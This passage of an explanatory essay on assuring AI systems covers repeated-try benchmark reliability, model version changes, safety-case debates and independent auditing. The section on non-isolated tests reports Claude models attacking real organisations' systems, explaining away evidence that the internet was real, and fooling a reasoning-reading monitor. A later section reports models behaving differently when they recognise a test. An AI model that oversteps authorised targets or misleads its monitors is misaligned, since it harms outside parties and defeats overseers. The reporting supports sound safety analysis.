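| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. Ranking models by single-try accuracy understates how much they differ in repeated use. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on the 16-try measure.

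Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers would expose many of GPT-6 Luna's errors, because they vary between attempts. It would expose very few of GPT-6.2 Astra's, because that model gets nearly the same questions wrong every time. If Astra's errors were independent, it would answer a question correctly in all 16 attempts only about 70% of the time. An agent that has to complete 16 unrelated steps of similar difficulty might have a success rate closer to that 70%, because one difficult question would no longer account for several of the errors.

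These percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and someone with that accuracy whose errors were independent would get 16 in a row right about a fifth of the time.

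The charity can best estimate the overall failure rate by testing 10,000 different emails once each. Repeated runs are worth adding for the most dangerous requests. If an email makes the assistant fail once in 20 runs, a single test will probably miss the fault, and the charity would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Suppliers who change the model

The charity's tests apply to the model it tested, but the supplier may replace that model without any action by the charity. Kelly and colleagues used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions in June and July 2026. Before they ran the final evaluation, Google withdrew the model and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers, who all work for Google, had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results.

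A model's settings matter as much as its version. Many models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. Lowering this reasoning setting from the highest level tested to low reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score from 80.5% to 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 67.6% to 35.3%. A charity that tested a model at a high setting and then switched to a cheaper one would be relying on evidence from a different system.

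The contract should therefore cover the settings as well as the version. The charity can also run the same 300 test emails every night. Each run would probably miss a fault that affects one email in 10,000, but would have about a 95% chance of catching a change that broke 1% of replies. If the supplier won't keep a version available until the charity has tested its replacement, the charity needs a way to answer emails without the assistant.

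### The tests that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

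The tests relied on a false assumption that the test environment was isolated. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so little else protected outside systems. An assurance case would make someone responsible for this assumption and include a check on it. For example, a small program could try to reach an outside address before and during each run, and end the run if it succeeded. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

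The instructions also never specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was wrong. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, covered the first three. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were explaining away good evidence that the internet was real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. In replays of the most serious incident, clearer signs that the systems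 were real made little difference to the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Assessors and designers of guards should therefore be cautious about taking a model's account of itself as evidence. One such guard, a language model that Anthropic used as a monitor, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed. This was a common-cause failure, because the model's mistaken account misled the guard as well as the model.

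The search for further cases had a similar weakness. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a group of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Claude read more closely the 9.2 million records picked out by the first stage of this second search, so an outside check is valuable. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate, with access to records and staff.

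### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a stop-sign detector, a language model may be able to tell a test from real use by clues such as an invented company name or a message that seems machine-written. Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it. If they do, good results will overstate the system's safety.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. The situation was in fact simulated, so the percentages may exaggerate what the model would do in a real system. But in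 the original incidents, the models had also concluded that the real internet was fake, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not ensure that real systems are safe from it.

Testers can make tests more like real use, although they can't be sure of removing every difference. The charity could mix its test emails into the normal queue and have staff audit a random sample of real replies. If 10,000 laboratory tests were clean and an audit of 1,000 replies found three disclosures, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because even at the highest disclosure rate compatible with the laboratory result, only about 0.4% of such audits would find three or more. The charity should then suspend the assistant and find out how the tests differed from real use.

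### Whether safety cases suit advanced AI

The charity's argument relies mostly on the limits outside the model. The model's developer has a harder task, because it wants to show that the model itself will not cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for advanced models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted safety case templates.

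Safety engineers have criticised these cases for using the name without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that many of them justify a model's safety at the point of release by citing tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. In one published template, the claim that a system poses "no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The charity's 10,000 tests show why a claim in that form cannot be established.

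Feakins and colleagues think the older methods still apply, provided that developers start with hazards, make claims about a stated context and maintain the safety case until the system is retired. Other researchers doubt the whole approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, while Bowen and colleagues object that testing can stop once somebody has written a convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence throughout and that nobody in safety engineering stops evaluating a system at release. This reply corrects a misunderstanding of the method but does less to address the worry about how a company under commercial pressure will use it.

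Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is more basic: nobody understands learned components well enough for classical assurance.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 gives each side some support. The company trained two versions, one with and one without early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of trying to force a solution. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

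A case maintained from the start of development would have linked those exercises to a hazard, and somebody would have had to justify removing them, which favours the safety engineers' position. But at the time Anthropic had little evidence that the exercises worked, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It still has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The critics also have a point, because a case could have recorded these gaps in knowledge but could not have filled them.

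An assurance claim can sometimes hold even if the developer doesn't understand how the model works. Banks don't understand how their cashiers' minds work, but they limit how much one cashier can transfer. The charity's claim still holds because its most important limits would apply whatever the model did. The objection is much stronger when the harm lies in the model's answer itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, or when an agent needs broad access to do its work. In those settings, developers can report test results and list the doubts, but they don't yet have grounds for the very high confidence needed when a hazard is catastrophic.

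### Who checks the developers' claims

Owners who build on these models usually have to take the developer's safety claims on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that such claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors.

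American developers have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the federation's objection will still apply.

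*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. Among other remedies, the committee suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

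Ministers had accepted part of the diagnosis before the report appeared. In a September letter to the committee, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. Narayan told Parliament the following month, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the country cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. Neither document committed the government to compulsory independent verification.

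On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that are advancing faster than people can make them safe. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that Burnham picked up many of the report's principles, though Byrne has an obvious interest in saying so. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, which would put the formal response in mid-January 2027.
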